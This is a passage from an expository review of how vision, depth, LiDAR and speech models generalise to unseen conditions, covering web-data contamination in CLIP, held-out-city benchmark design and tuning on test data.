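Adding the other two datasets to Waymo cut the relative error on TruckScenes by 7% to 22%, depending on the network. Altering the existing scans to imitate other sensors, by shifting their height and deleting some of the laser beams, cut it by a further 3% to 25%. These simple alterations therefore sometimes helped as much as two more datasets. Errors fell on both familiar datasets and TruckScenes as the training data grew, but the altered scans mattered much more on TruckScenes.

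The joint models also did better on a second unseen dataset, AEVAScenes, whose LiDARs work on a different principle from the usual spinning units. Their relative errors were 17% to 30% lower than the best single-dataset model's. AEVAScenes is too small to train a native model, so the column drop is unknown.

Li and colleagues also trained Flow4D to classify each point. On TruckScenes, the joint model had a lower relative error for motion than the native one (0.288 compared with 0.462), but it classified points less accurately. Its mean IoU was 40.5, compared with 64.6 for the native model, and its IoU for cars was 53.5, compared with 91.0. They suggest that motion follows the same physics everywhere, while each dataset's makers choose their own categories. For example, nuScenes excludes the rider from its "bicycle" class, while Waymo includes the rider. Car labels are much less ambiguous,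 though, so the unfamiliar viewpoint and scenes probably contributed too.

This doesn't show that joint training harms naming on a new sensor, because no model trained on a single foreign dataset was evaluated on the same test. Rist and colleagues did include such models in their comparison, and training on two source datasets gave better results than training on one.

### Depth from datasets with different scales

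Datasets for estimating depth from a single image were hard to pool because their labels measure different things. Laser scanners record distance in metres. Reconstructions from ordinary photographs give the shape of a scene but not its size, and 3D films give the offset between the left and right views, often from unknown cameras. A network trained to match all these numbers directly would have conflicting training targets.

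MiDaS, which Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues described in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020), avoids this by ignoring scale and offset. For each image, the network predicts a value dᵢ for every pixel i, related to the inverse of its distance. Before computing the loss, the training procedure finds the scale s and shift t that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels dᵢ*, for example by minimising

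Σ (s · dᵢ + t − dᵢ*)²

Training penalises only the error that remains after the network's predictions are multiplied by s and shifted by t. Suppose the network predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three pixels. If a laser dataset gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then s = 0.1 and t = 0 produce a perfect match. If a film gives 5, 7 and 9, then s = 2 and t = 3 produce one too. The same predictions therefore fit both datasets. Ranftl and colleagues trained on several such sources and tested on datasets that had supplied no training images. This kind of test became the standard way to evaluate depth models.

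The drawback is that MiDaS doesn't output metres. The same prediction puts the three pixels 10, 5 and 3.3 m away if s = 0.1, and twice as far away if s = 0.05. Later models recover metres by accounting for the camera's focal length. Metric3D, by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), converts its training data as if one standard camera had taken every picture, then converts the predictions back. When the focal length isn't recorded, Depth Pro, by Bochkovskii, Delaunoy and colleagues (2024), estimates it from the image.

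### Depth models on unseen datasets

Some depth models learn without distance labels. They predict the depth of one video frame, use it to reconstruct a neighbouring frame, and learn from the reconstruction error. Because they can train on any video, these models should be easy to scale up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Discriminate Scene Structures Makes Self-Supervised Depth Learning Scalable* by training four existing methods on a mixture of three driving datasets and one indoor dataset, NYUv2.

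When networks were trained on the datasets together rather than separately, the average error in distance rose in 13 of 15 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. One method's error on NYUv2 rose from 15.1% to 33.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that these networks rely on the typical layout of a dataset, such as a road receding to a vanishing point, and that layouts from different datasets conflict. But they also cut the number of passes through the data to a third to keep the total amount of training similar, so each network saw each image less often. At least three of the four networks were also small, with 3 to 15 million parameters.

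The paper's own method, MaSS, keeps features that describe a scene's layout apart from features that describe its objects. It has 93 million parameters, including those of a frozen DINOv2 network. Training on the mixture lowered its error on all four datasets. Size and pretraining alone don't explain this, because attaching a standard depth predictor to DINOv2 and training on the same mixture gave an error of at least 12.9% on NYUv2, compared with 10.4% for MaSS.

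The next table gives MaSS's average error on datasets it was not trained on. The single training dataset is KITTI for the first four rows and NYUv2 for the rest. The last column shows the error after adding 50,000 images from TartanAir, a set of simulated scenes, to the 150,000 in the mixture.

| Unseen dataset | One dataset (%) | Four datasets (%) | Four datasets and TartanAir (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
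| Waymo | 14.1 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| DrivingStereo | 13.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Cityscapes | 13.2 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DIML | 11.5 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| iBims-1 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| SUN-RGBD | 13.9 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| 7-Scenes | 14.4 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| DIODE | 31.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

The mixture helped on all eight datasets. Some of the benefit may come from giving the mixed model more images, and at higher resolution. TartanAir clearly improved results only on DIML and slightly raised the error on three others. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.3% gain on the two most unusual datasets, DIML and DIODE, but all of it comes from DIML.

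Training on more images didn't always reduce error. KBR++, a competing model trained on 2.2 million images from online videos, had a higher average error than the mixed MaSS on Waymo (16.0% compared with 12.3%), DrivingStereo, Cityscapes and DIML, although the differences on the last two were tiny. MaSS used about a fifteenth as many images, but three of its four training datasets were driving datasets and therefore similar to most of these test datasets. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effects of the training data's relevance and size.

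Among models trained with distance labels, Depth Anything V2 used 62 million images and Marigold used 74,000. On the seven datasets where both have scores, Depth Anything V2's error was 14% to 34% lower. Marigold started from Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from a web-scale dataset. This may explain why the improvement seems modest for more than 800 times as many images. The researchers also aligned the two models' outputs with the true depths in different ways.

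That alignment limits what the tests can show about safety, because a vehicle on the road has no true distances to rescale its predictions with. Before scoring MaSS, Zhang and colleagues rescaled its predictions so that their median matched the median of the true distances. The labelled models' predictions were fitted to the true values in both scale and shift. A depth model could therefore place every car at twice its real distance and still get a perfect score.

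### Speech recognition

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is the best-known example of a large, varied training set improving performance on other datasets. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it. They compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks.

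Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set, but Whisper made far fewer errors on other data. Across 13 other English test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged a 29.3% word error rate and Whisper 12.8%. On recordings of dinner parties, their error rates were 65.8% and 25.5%.

The LibriSpeech comparison also favoured wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on that dataset. Whisper wasn't trained on any of the test datasets, so its consistent scores don't show that it performs as well on new data as on its training data. It still got 36.4% of words wrong in meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The models differed in more than training data, so the comparison can't show how much of Whisper's advantage came from the amount of training audio and how much from its variety.

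Radford and colleagues measured the effect of quantity separately by training a medium-sized Whisper model on random fractions of the data, which kept the mix of sources roughly the same. The table gives average word error rates. The third column subtracts a floor of 9.8%, chosen here to fit the formula for error against sample size.

| Hours of audio | English (%) | English, above a 9.8% floor | Other languages (%) |
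|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 4.6 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 29.2 |

Up to 54,486 hours of training audio, each doubling roughly halved the gap between the English error rate and its floor. The next twelvefold increase lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that a larger model or longer training might make better use of the extra data, in which case the floor is partly due to the model. Error rates were still falling for the other languages, each of which had far less audio.

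OpenAI kept adding data, training Whisper large-v3 (2023) on about 5 million hours of audio, 4 million of which an earlier Whisper model had transcribed. It reported 10% to 20% fewer errors than the previous version. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) used far less data. Its model, Canary, learned four languages from about 86,000 hours and made fewer errors on average than Whisper large-v3. But Canary's training data included the training portions of several of the test collections, among them LibriSpeech and Common Voice. This overlap in sources probably explains some of its advantage, so the result doesn't show that 86,000 hours would be enough for unfamiliar kinds of recordings.

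## Have models trained on web data learned to generalise, or had they seen the test conditions?

Like Canary, image models trained on web-scale datasets may score well partly because their training data resemble the tests. Much of the research on this question concerns CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet by matching each image in a large batch with its own caption. It classifies a new picture by picking the closest match among short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

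*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on seven variants of ImageNet. The variants included ImageNetV2, black-and-white drawings (ImageNet-Sketch), paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet). ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on the variants as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the variants by up to 75%.

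This looked like a solution because years of work on training methods had barely improved effective robustness, the accuracy on new data beyond what a model's score on the original test predicts. Training on ImageNet also seemed to contribute to the problem. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's training images to fit a new classifier to CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the variants fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

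Radford and colleagues were cautious about why CLIP was robust. They noted that its large and varied training set might be the reason, and that a model could still exploit misleading patterns if they appeared in both its web data and the test images.

### Captions or images?

CLIP differed from earlier models in the amount of training data, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training task of matching images to captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences as explanations for CLIP's robustness to distribution shift and concluded that the choice of images was almost entirely responsible.

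To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs paired with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both networks had about the same effective robustness as other ImageNet models, and far less than OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also finds no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on this captioned version of ImageNet.

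Fang and colleagues then trained a network on 15 million YFCC images without any text. They next taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the variants. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the full captions had added little.

The number of images doesn't explain the robustness either. Earlier studies, including the one by Miller and colleagues, found that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

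Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity. Web collections might instead help because they contain more pictures like those in the variants.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report results in *Quality Not Quantity* that fit the second explanation, that models had seen the test conditions. They trained CLIP models on six web sources, using between 5 and 15 million images from each. Images from the stock photo agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and those from the discussion site Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources followed the same line. If web images taught a general ability to cope with new conditions, one would expect the same source to do well on every variant.

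Mixing two training sources gave lower effective robustness than using the better source alone. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, effective robustness was between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. It was also in between when they used all 30 million images. The larger set can still raise accuracy, as a second LiDAR dataset did for segmentation, but it doesn't raise the accuracy expected on other test sets at a given ImageNet score.

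### Removing near-copies

ImageNet-Sketch tests a model trained on ImageNet under new conditions, because ImageNet contains very few drawings. The web contains many, so a model trained on web data may have seen near-copies of the test images (sample contamination) or other images of the same kind or style (domain contamination).

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-copies in LAION-400M, a public dataset often used to reproduce CLIP, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match. This correlation doesn't prove that the copies helped, because a typical drawing of a cat may be both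 easier to recognise and more common online.

They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, measured as the cosine between their CLIP features. The rule was to delete x from LAION if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > the highest similarity between t and any ImageNet training image

Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a test sketch of a goldfinch has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule then deletes every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch, probably including other drawings of goldfinches. Applying the rule to every test image leaves LAION with no closer match to any of them than ImageNet has.

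The researchers first reduced LAION to 200 million images by deleting ones that closely resembled one another. Applying the rule to six test sets at once then removed about 12 million of these. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies can't explain most of CLIP's performance.

In a cruder experiment in the same paper, however, deleting the 50 million or more images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Images only loosely similar to the test set evidently matter too, and the stricter rule leaves most of them in place. For example, it would keep a drawing of a teapot that is no closer to any test sketch than an ImageNet photograph is.

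### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that drawings, paintings and similar images still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or roughly 12 million images. The researchers set out to remove all of these images.

They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. Images with fine texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures such as collages as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the thresholds for 98% precision on the validation images, meaning that 98% of the images accepted as natural were labelled natural, and likewise for renditions. On separate test images, precision was 95% for natural images and 98% for renditions. Because the thresholds were so strict, the classifier accepted only 44% of the natural images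 in the test set.

With these thresholds, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With the classifiers' default thresholds, the shares were 13.9% and 1.2%.

LAION-Natural consists of the 57 million images accepted as natural, meaning photographs and photograph-like pictures, and LAION-Rendition consists of the 16 million accepted as renditions. The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural, on 57 million random LAION images, and on two mixtures of the same size. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, because many of these sets contained the wrong kind of image. For instance, 101 of the 1,000 images they labelled from a test set of paintings were natural.

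The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

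The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random LAION images. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so a general lack of knowledge about the objects is unlikely to explain the gap. The mix of objects might still matter, because the researchers didn't match the objects shown in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition.

Classifier errors probably make the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is, since any renditions left in LAION-Natural would have helped the model. The random set also contained many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacked, which could explain part of the difference between the models trained on the two sets. But adding only clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

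On most rendition test sets, models trained on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on the same number of randomly sampled images, whether the training sets had 4 million or 57 million images. Adding natural images raised accuracy but left the relative gap about the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger datasets, which is plausible but untested.

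CLIP did generalise to some extent. The rendition test sets have at least 200 classes, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5% or less, far below 17.8%. On unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of LAION images. However, LAION-Natural could contain similar photographs, and nobody removed them.

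### How many renditions are enough?

Replacing 13 million photographs, just under a quarter of the training set, with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Replacing another 3 million raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.3 more points.

The best overall mixture is less clear, because the paper's text gives one to three natural images for each rendition, while a figure caption gives the reverse, one to three renditions for each natural image. The results in the table show that good accuracy on both kinds of image doesn't require a large majority of renditions.

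In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the number of natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Models apparently learn from natural images much of what they need to recognise renditions, but they also need to train on some renditions to make use of it.

### Replacing blur and JPEG with new distortions

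Artificial distortions have the same problem as drawings. ImageNet-C, a standard test since 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation images. These changes were new to models trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web has many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these distortions and easily found similar images.

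LAION-C uses six distortions chosen to be rare even online. Each has five levels of intensity, and at the highest level either people or a typical vision transformer does no better than guessing. The task is to sort images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing is right about 6% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal chatbot models and 19 people. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA had the highest overall score. ResNet-50 is an older type of network trained only on ImageNet.

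| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs replace tiles of similar colour | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines: short line segments replace the picture | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch: parts of the picture and its colours shift sideways | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
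| Geometric shapes: coloured figures cover the object | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the object | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2. Like GPT-4o, it dates from 2024, so these scores don't show how current multimodal models would do.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. EVA's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, where it averages 77 and the best human averages 47. On the first three, which break up the whole picture, EVA averages 58 and the best human averages 64.

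EVA was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help it recognise covered objects. The shapes and stickers may therefore be closer to EVA's training than they appear. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models probably use the background as a shortcut to guess its class.

The human scores are also conservative, because people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds and had two seconds to answer. Models and people mostly failed on different images, so equal accuracy doesn't mean they recognise objects the same way.

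Some of LAION-C's distortions probably appear on the web, where people post photo mosaics and glitch art. Li and colleagues measured the distance between sets of image features and found LAION-C almost twice as far from LAION as ImageNet-C is (about 70 compared with 40). This supports their claim that the distortions are less familiar, but it can't show that no training image had them.

They also trained a large vision transformer on images with the LAION-C distortions, to check that the pictures still contained enough information to classify them. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitches and from 88.2% to 97.8% on checkerboards. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about the starting scores for shapes and stickers.) The model had already been trained on about two billion LAION images, yet training on the distortions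 added 10 to 42 points.

### Is coverage enough?

These results could mean that users only need the training data to cover the kinds of images they work with. Someone who wants to search an archive of drawings benefits from CLIP's accuracy on drawings, however the model acquired it. If the training data lacks a kind of image, adding examples can be an easy fix, as the mixtures of photographs and renditions show.

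The other reading is that these models do well because their training data covered the test conditions, and that they will do worse in conditions it did not cover. The LAION-Natural experiment supports this for a large change of style. Removing one condition from a huge training set cut accuracy in that condition by more than half. A good score on drawings from a model trained on drawings is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform with, say, a new type of camera.

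LAION-C is evidence against the view that models trained on web data do well only because they had seen the test conditions. Modern models score about three times as high as ResNet-50 on distortions that were probably rare in their training data, so they have gained some ability to handle new images. It is hard to attribute this gain to web data, because the models also differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training method. Familiarity still matters, since training on the distortions raises scores by 10 to 42 points.

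Under both explanations, a model can work well in conditions that its training data cover. The explanations differ on conditions missing from the data, where the evidence favours partial generalisation with a large loss in performance. Coverage is a reasonable basis for trusting a model only if somebody has checked that it includes the conditions of use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and text, lists medical images, documents, and unusual lighting and viewpoints among the settings where models that ordinarily score well may do much worse.

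### Multimodal models in 2026

Recent work also finds weaknesses under changed conditions in multimodal models, which answer questions about images. *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on satellite and aerial images, reviews studies in which damaged images substantially affected the models' reasoning. The effect varied with the type of damage, the task and the model. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change the answer.

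*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 41,000 image-question pairs to test whether models can recognise when a change makes a question unanswerable. A model should decline to answer if the change affects the subject of the question, but still answer if it affects something else. Current models struggle to do both, although further training can help.

This failure differs from CLIP's lower accuracy on drawings, because a model can recognise everything in the picture and still do badly on MMOOC by answering too readily or refusing too often. But in a system that people rely on, a confident answer about something that isn't there may be worse than an ordinary misclassification.

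*OODBench* (2026) automates the selection of out-of-distribution images for models trained on web data, so that researchers can add new sources of data with little manual work. But whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on, and outsiders don't know what many leading models were trained on.

### Testing a model with undisclosed training data

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of overlap with the test sets. Nguyen and colleagues list several other image-text models with private datasets, including Google's ALIGN and BASIC. The LAION experiments concern public reproductions of CLIP, so their results apply to OpenAI's model only if its private data are similar.

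A test can measure how well a model works in a particular condition even when the training data is unavailable. A low score reveals a problem whatever the model was trained on. A high score suggests the model will work for users who face the same condition, but it can't show whether the model would work in a condition absent from its training data.

New test images reduce the risk of near-copies in the training data. *MMBench-Live* (2026) is a benchmark for multimodal models that is continuously updated because leaked text or images can inflate scores on a fixed test. Images created after a model finished training can't have been in its training data. But updating doesn't remove domain contamination, since a new drawing may look much like millions of older ones.

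Testers can also invent conditions that are unlikely to exist online, as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C. The resulting images may be unlike anything the model will meet in use, so failing on them doesn't necessarily mean it will fail in use. The conditions also stop being new once developers train on them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but outsiders can't check whether developers comply if the training data are secret.

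A third option is to train substitute models on public data, with and without the condition in question, and measure the difference. This gives the clearest evidence of what exposure contributes, but it requires a lot of computing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips to train about 28 models for their 2024 study. The method also requires a condition that people can label consistently. Even for drawings and photographs, a majority vote that included two additional annotators changed 7% of the original test labels, and a condition such as "unusual traffic" would be much harder to define.

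## How should a benchmark test a safety claim about new conditions?

Many safety claims are as vague as "unusual traffic", which has to be defined before anyone can collect test images of it. "The detector finds pedestrians reliably" leaves out the location, the camera, and how many misses would be too many. A claim that a test could prove wrong has to include all three, as in this invented example.

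| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | City streets at night, dry or wet, in American cities with more than 100,000 people |
| Equipment | One model of camera, mounted at one height |
| Trial | A pedestrian comes within 30 m of the car |
| Error | The detector fails to report that pedestrian for half a second or longer |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 error in 10,000 trials |
| Confidence | 95% |

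Engineers call the conditions in which they intend a system to work its operational design domain. The camera and its mounting are part of the system, so the claim lists them separately. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere never misses one. For the same reason, the developer has to finalise the detector's settings before the test.

The threshold is still ambiguous because it could apply to the average over all the cities or to each city separately. An average below 1 in 10,000 does not protect people in a city where the rate is 1 in 500, but a limit for every city is much harder to test.

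### Hold out whole cities

Randomly splitting video frames puts neighbouring frames of the same street in both the training and test sets. Keeping each recording in one set doesn't fully solve this, because cars pass through the same places more than once. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) finds this overlap in datasets used to train models that map the road from a car's sensors. In Argoverse 2, about 45% of validation samples and 42% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample, and the overlap is larger in nuScenes. A model could do well on such a test by remembering the streets, so a test of the pedestrian claim needs cities that are absent from the training data.

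*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets, most of which hold out whole groups, such as hospitals, countries or camera traps (fixed cameras that photograph passing animals). The table shows results for standard training on five of the image datasets. Each row uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Held out for testing | Reference score | Score on held-out groups |
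|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals | Camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumours in tissue slides | One hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat from above | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identify gene treatments from images of cells | Laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Classify land use from satellite images (worst region) | Years from 2016 | 48.6 | 32.3 |

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets for WILDS on which performance dropped, so their results show that large losses occur in realistic settings, but not how common they are. The splits are still in use. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), for example, follows WILDS's rules for scoring the worst-performing region in satellite images.

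### Compare models on the same test data

The wheat models were trained on images of fields in Europe and tested on images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a low score might come from harder images rather than a failure to generalise. As with the column drop, a native model, meaning one trained on images from the test countries, would settle the question. But training one fairly would take as much labelled data from those countries as the original training set contained.

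Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training set with images from the test countries, kept its total size about the same, and tested the model on other images from those countries. This reference model scored 63.3, so most of the 13.7-point gap is unlikely to come from the test countries' fields being harder. The comparison may slightly understate the gap, because the reference model had to learn both the original fields and those in the test countries.

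For the camera traps, WILDS used the model's performance on new photographs from its training cameras as the reference. This is reasonable because it divided more than 300 cameras at random, so the test cameras should be about as difficult as the others. WILDS also used the training hospitals as the reference for tissue slides, but it had only one test hospital, so some of the 22.9-point gap in accuracy could arise because that hospital's slides are harder to read.

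A reference model trained in the new conditions helps to explain why a detector fails there. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in Phoenix at night, and so does a detector trained there. More training data from Phoenix may not help much, whereas a better camera might. The claim that the pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 is false whatever the cause.

The labels also have to match the claim. Before the test, the developer has to decide whether a cyclist, a person in a wheelchair or a driver standing beside a parked car counts as a pedestrian, then have annotators apply that rule to both the training and test data. The annotators also have to be very thorough. If they overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the detector tends to miss the same badly lit people, the test will not count those misses, so it can't establish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, however many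 images it contains.

### Separate the sensor from the place

Suppose a company trains its detector in Boston with camera A and plans to use it in Phoenix with camera B. These invented miss rates per 10,000 pedestrians show why it should test all four combinations:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 3 |
| Phoenix | 2 | 9 |

Changing both the city and the camera results in 9 misses, because each change makes the other's effect worse. Changing the city alone adds 1 miss and changing the camera alone adds 2, so the total would be 4 if the effects simply added up. Testing only camera B in Phoenix would reveal the 9 misses but not their cause. Controlled sensor studies such as CamShift can measure the effect of changing the camera, but not the combined effect of changing the camera and the city.

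Real shifts can combine like this. In WILDS's satellite images, Koh and colleagues saw no difference in accuracy between regions until the test images also came from later years. In their poverty-mapping data, moving to new countries widened the gap in performance between urban and rural areas. They didn't find this effect in every dataset, which is a reason to test the combination instead of assuming it will be harmless or harmful.

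Crossing factors, such as breed and background, can also expose shortcuts. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to create *Spawrious*, a dataset of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, the training data showed most bulldogs in a desert (97% in the first half of the data and 87% in the second) and most labradors on dirt. The test images showed every bulldog on dirt and every labrador in the desert, so a model that had learned to identify the breeds by background would confuse the two.

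For one type of network, the best of five special methods averaged 71.9% over the six versions of this test, compared with 63.1% for standard training. Lynch and colleagues tuned the methods with the procedure from DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that no special method beat standard training by more than one point on average. Whether such methods seem worthwhile therefore depends on which shift the benchmark tests.

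Lynch and colleagues selected their easy, medium and hard versions by how well standard training did on them, which may exaggerate its weakness on the hard ones. But standard training also scored about 11 points below the best method on both easy versions, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Choose the model without the test cities

A developer usually trains many versions of a detector and keeps the best. A developer who keeps the version that scores best in the test cities has used the test data, even though no model trained on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much this matters by choosing each method's settings in three ways. The table compares the accuracy of standard training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on ColoredMNIST, the coloured handwritten digits. IRM looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every training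 group.

| Data used to choose the settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training groups | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training group in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test group | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing settings with test data gives IRM a lead of nearly 12 points, but the lead disappears when they are chosen with held-out examples from the training groups. A paper that reported only the last row would make IRM look like a solution, even though a developer entering a new city would have no labelled data from there to find those settings.

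Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. They allow results chosen on test data only if researchers label them as such and limit access to the data. In their own study, they limited each method to 20 tries. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all, because a method can win through a lucky search.

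Studies disagree somewhat over what to use instead. In DomainBed, held-out examples from the training groups led to better choices of settings than leaving out one group at a time. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that a separate set of unfamiliar groups worked at least as well as held-out examples from the training groups, perhaps because WILDS has many more groups and they resemble one another more. For the pedestrian detector, one would divide the cities into three sets, for training, for choosing settings and for a single final test.

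Test data can also leak in through a network's pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's usual definition of the problem doesn't cover these weights. A detector may have trained only on Boston, but if it was pretrained on web videos of Phoenix, then Phoenix isn't a new city for it. The developer has to check the pretraining data for any images of the test cities as well as for near-copies of the test images, since removing the copies leaves other images of those cities in the data.

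### Report the worst city and the dangerous errors

On WILDS's satellite images, one model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. The training data contain far fewer images from Africa. WILDS scores a model by its accuracy in its worst region, so this model scores 32.8%.

The lowest score among many small groups is partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 cities, and it is tested on 100 images from each city. The lowest city score will be about 84% on average. A benchmark should therefore report the number of test images and a confidence interval for each city, and confirm a surprisingly bad result with new data. For Amazon reviews, which come from thousands of reviewers, Koh and colleagues report the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers instead of the minimum.

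The type of error a benchmark measures matters as much as the group it tests. When Koh and colleagues considered BDD100K for WILDS, they trained a model to identify which kinds of object appear somewhere in each image, and found no substantial drop in performance across drivers, weather, times of day or places. Other studies had found drops on the same data for detection and segmentation. A model can correctly classify an image as containing a pedestrian because it detects someone on the far pavement, while missing the person stepping off the kerb. The WILDS result is therefore no evidence for the claim about pedestrians within 30 m, even though the data come from the right kind of road.

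For that claim, the main result should be the number of pedestrians missed for half a second or longer, broken down by city, rain and distance. Average precision is still useful for comparing detectors, but it combines misses with false alarms and gives a distant pedestrian as much weight as one in front of the car.

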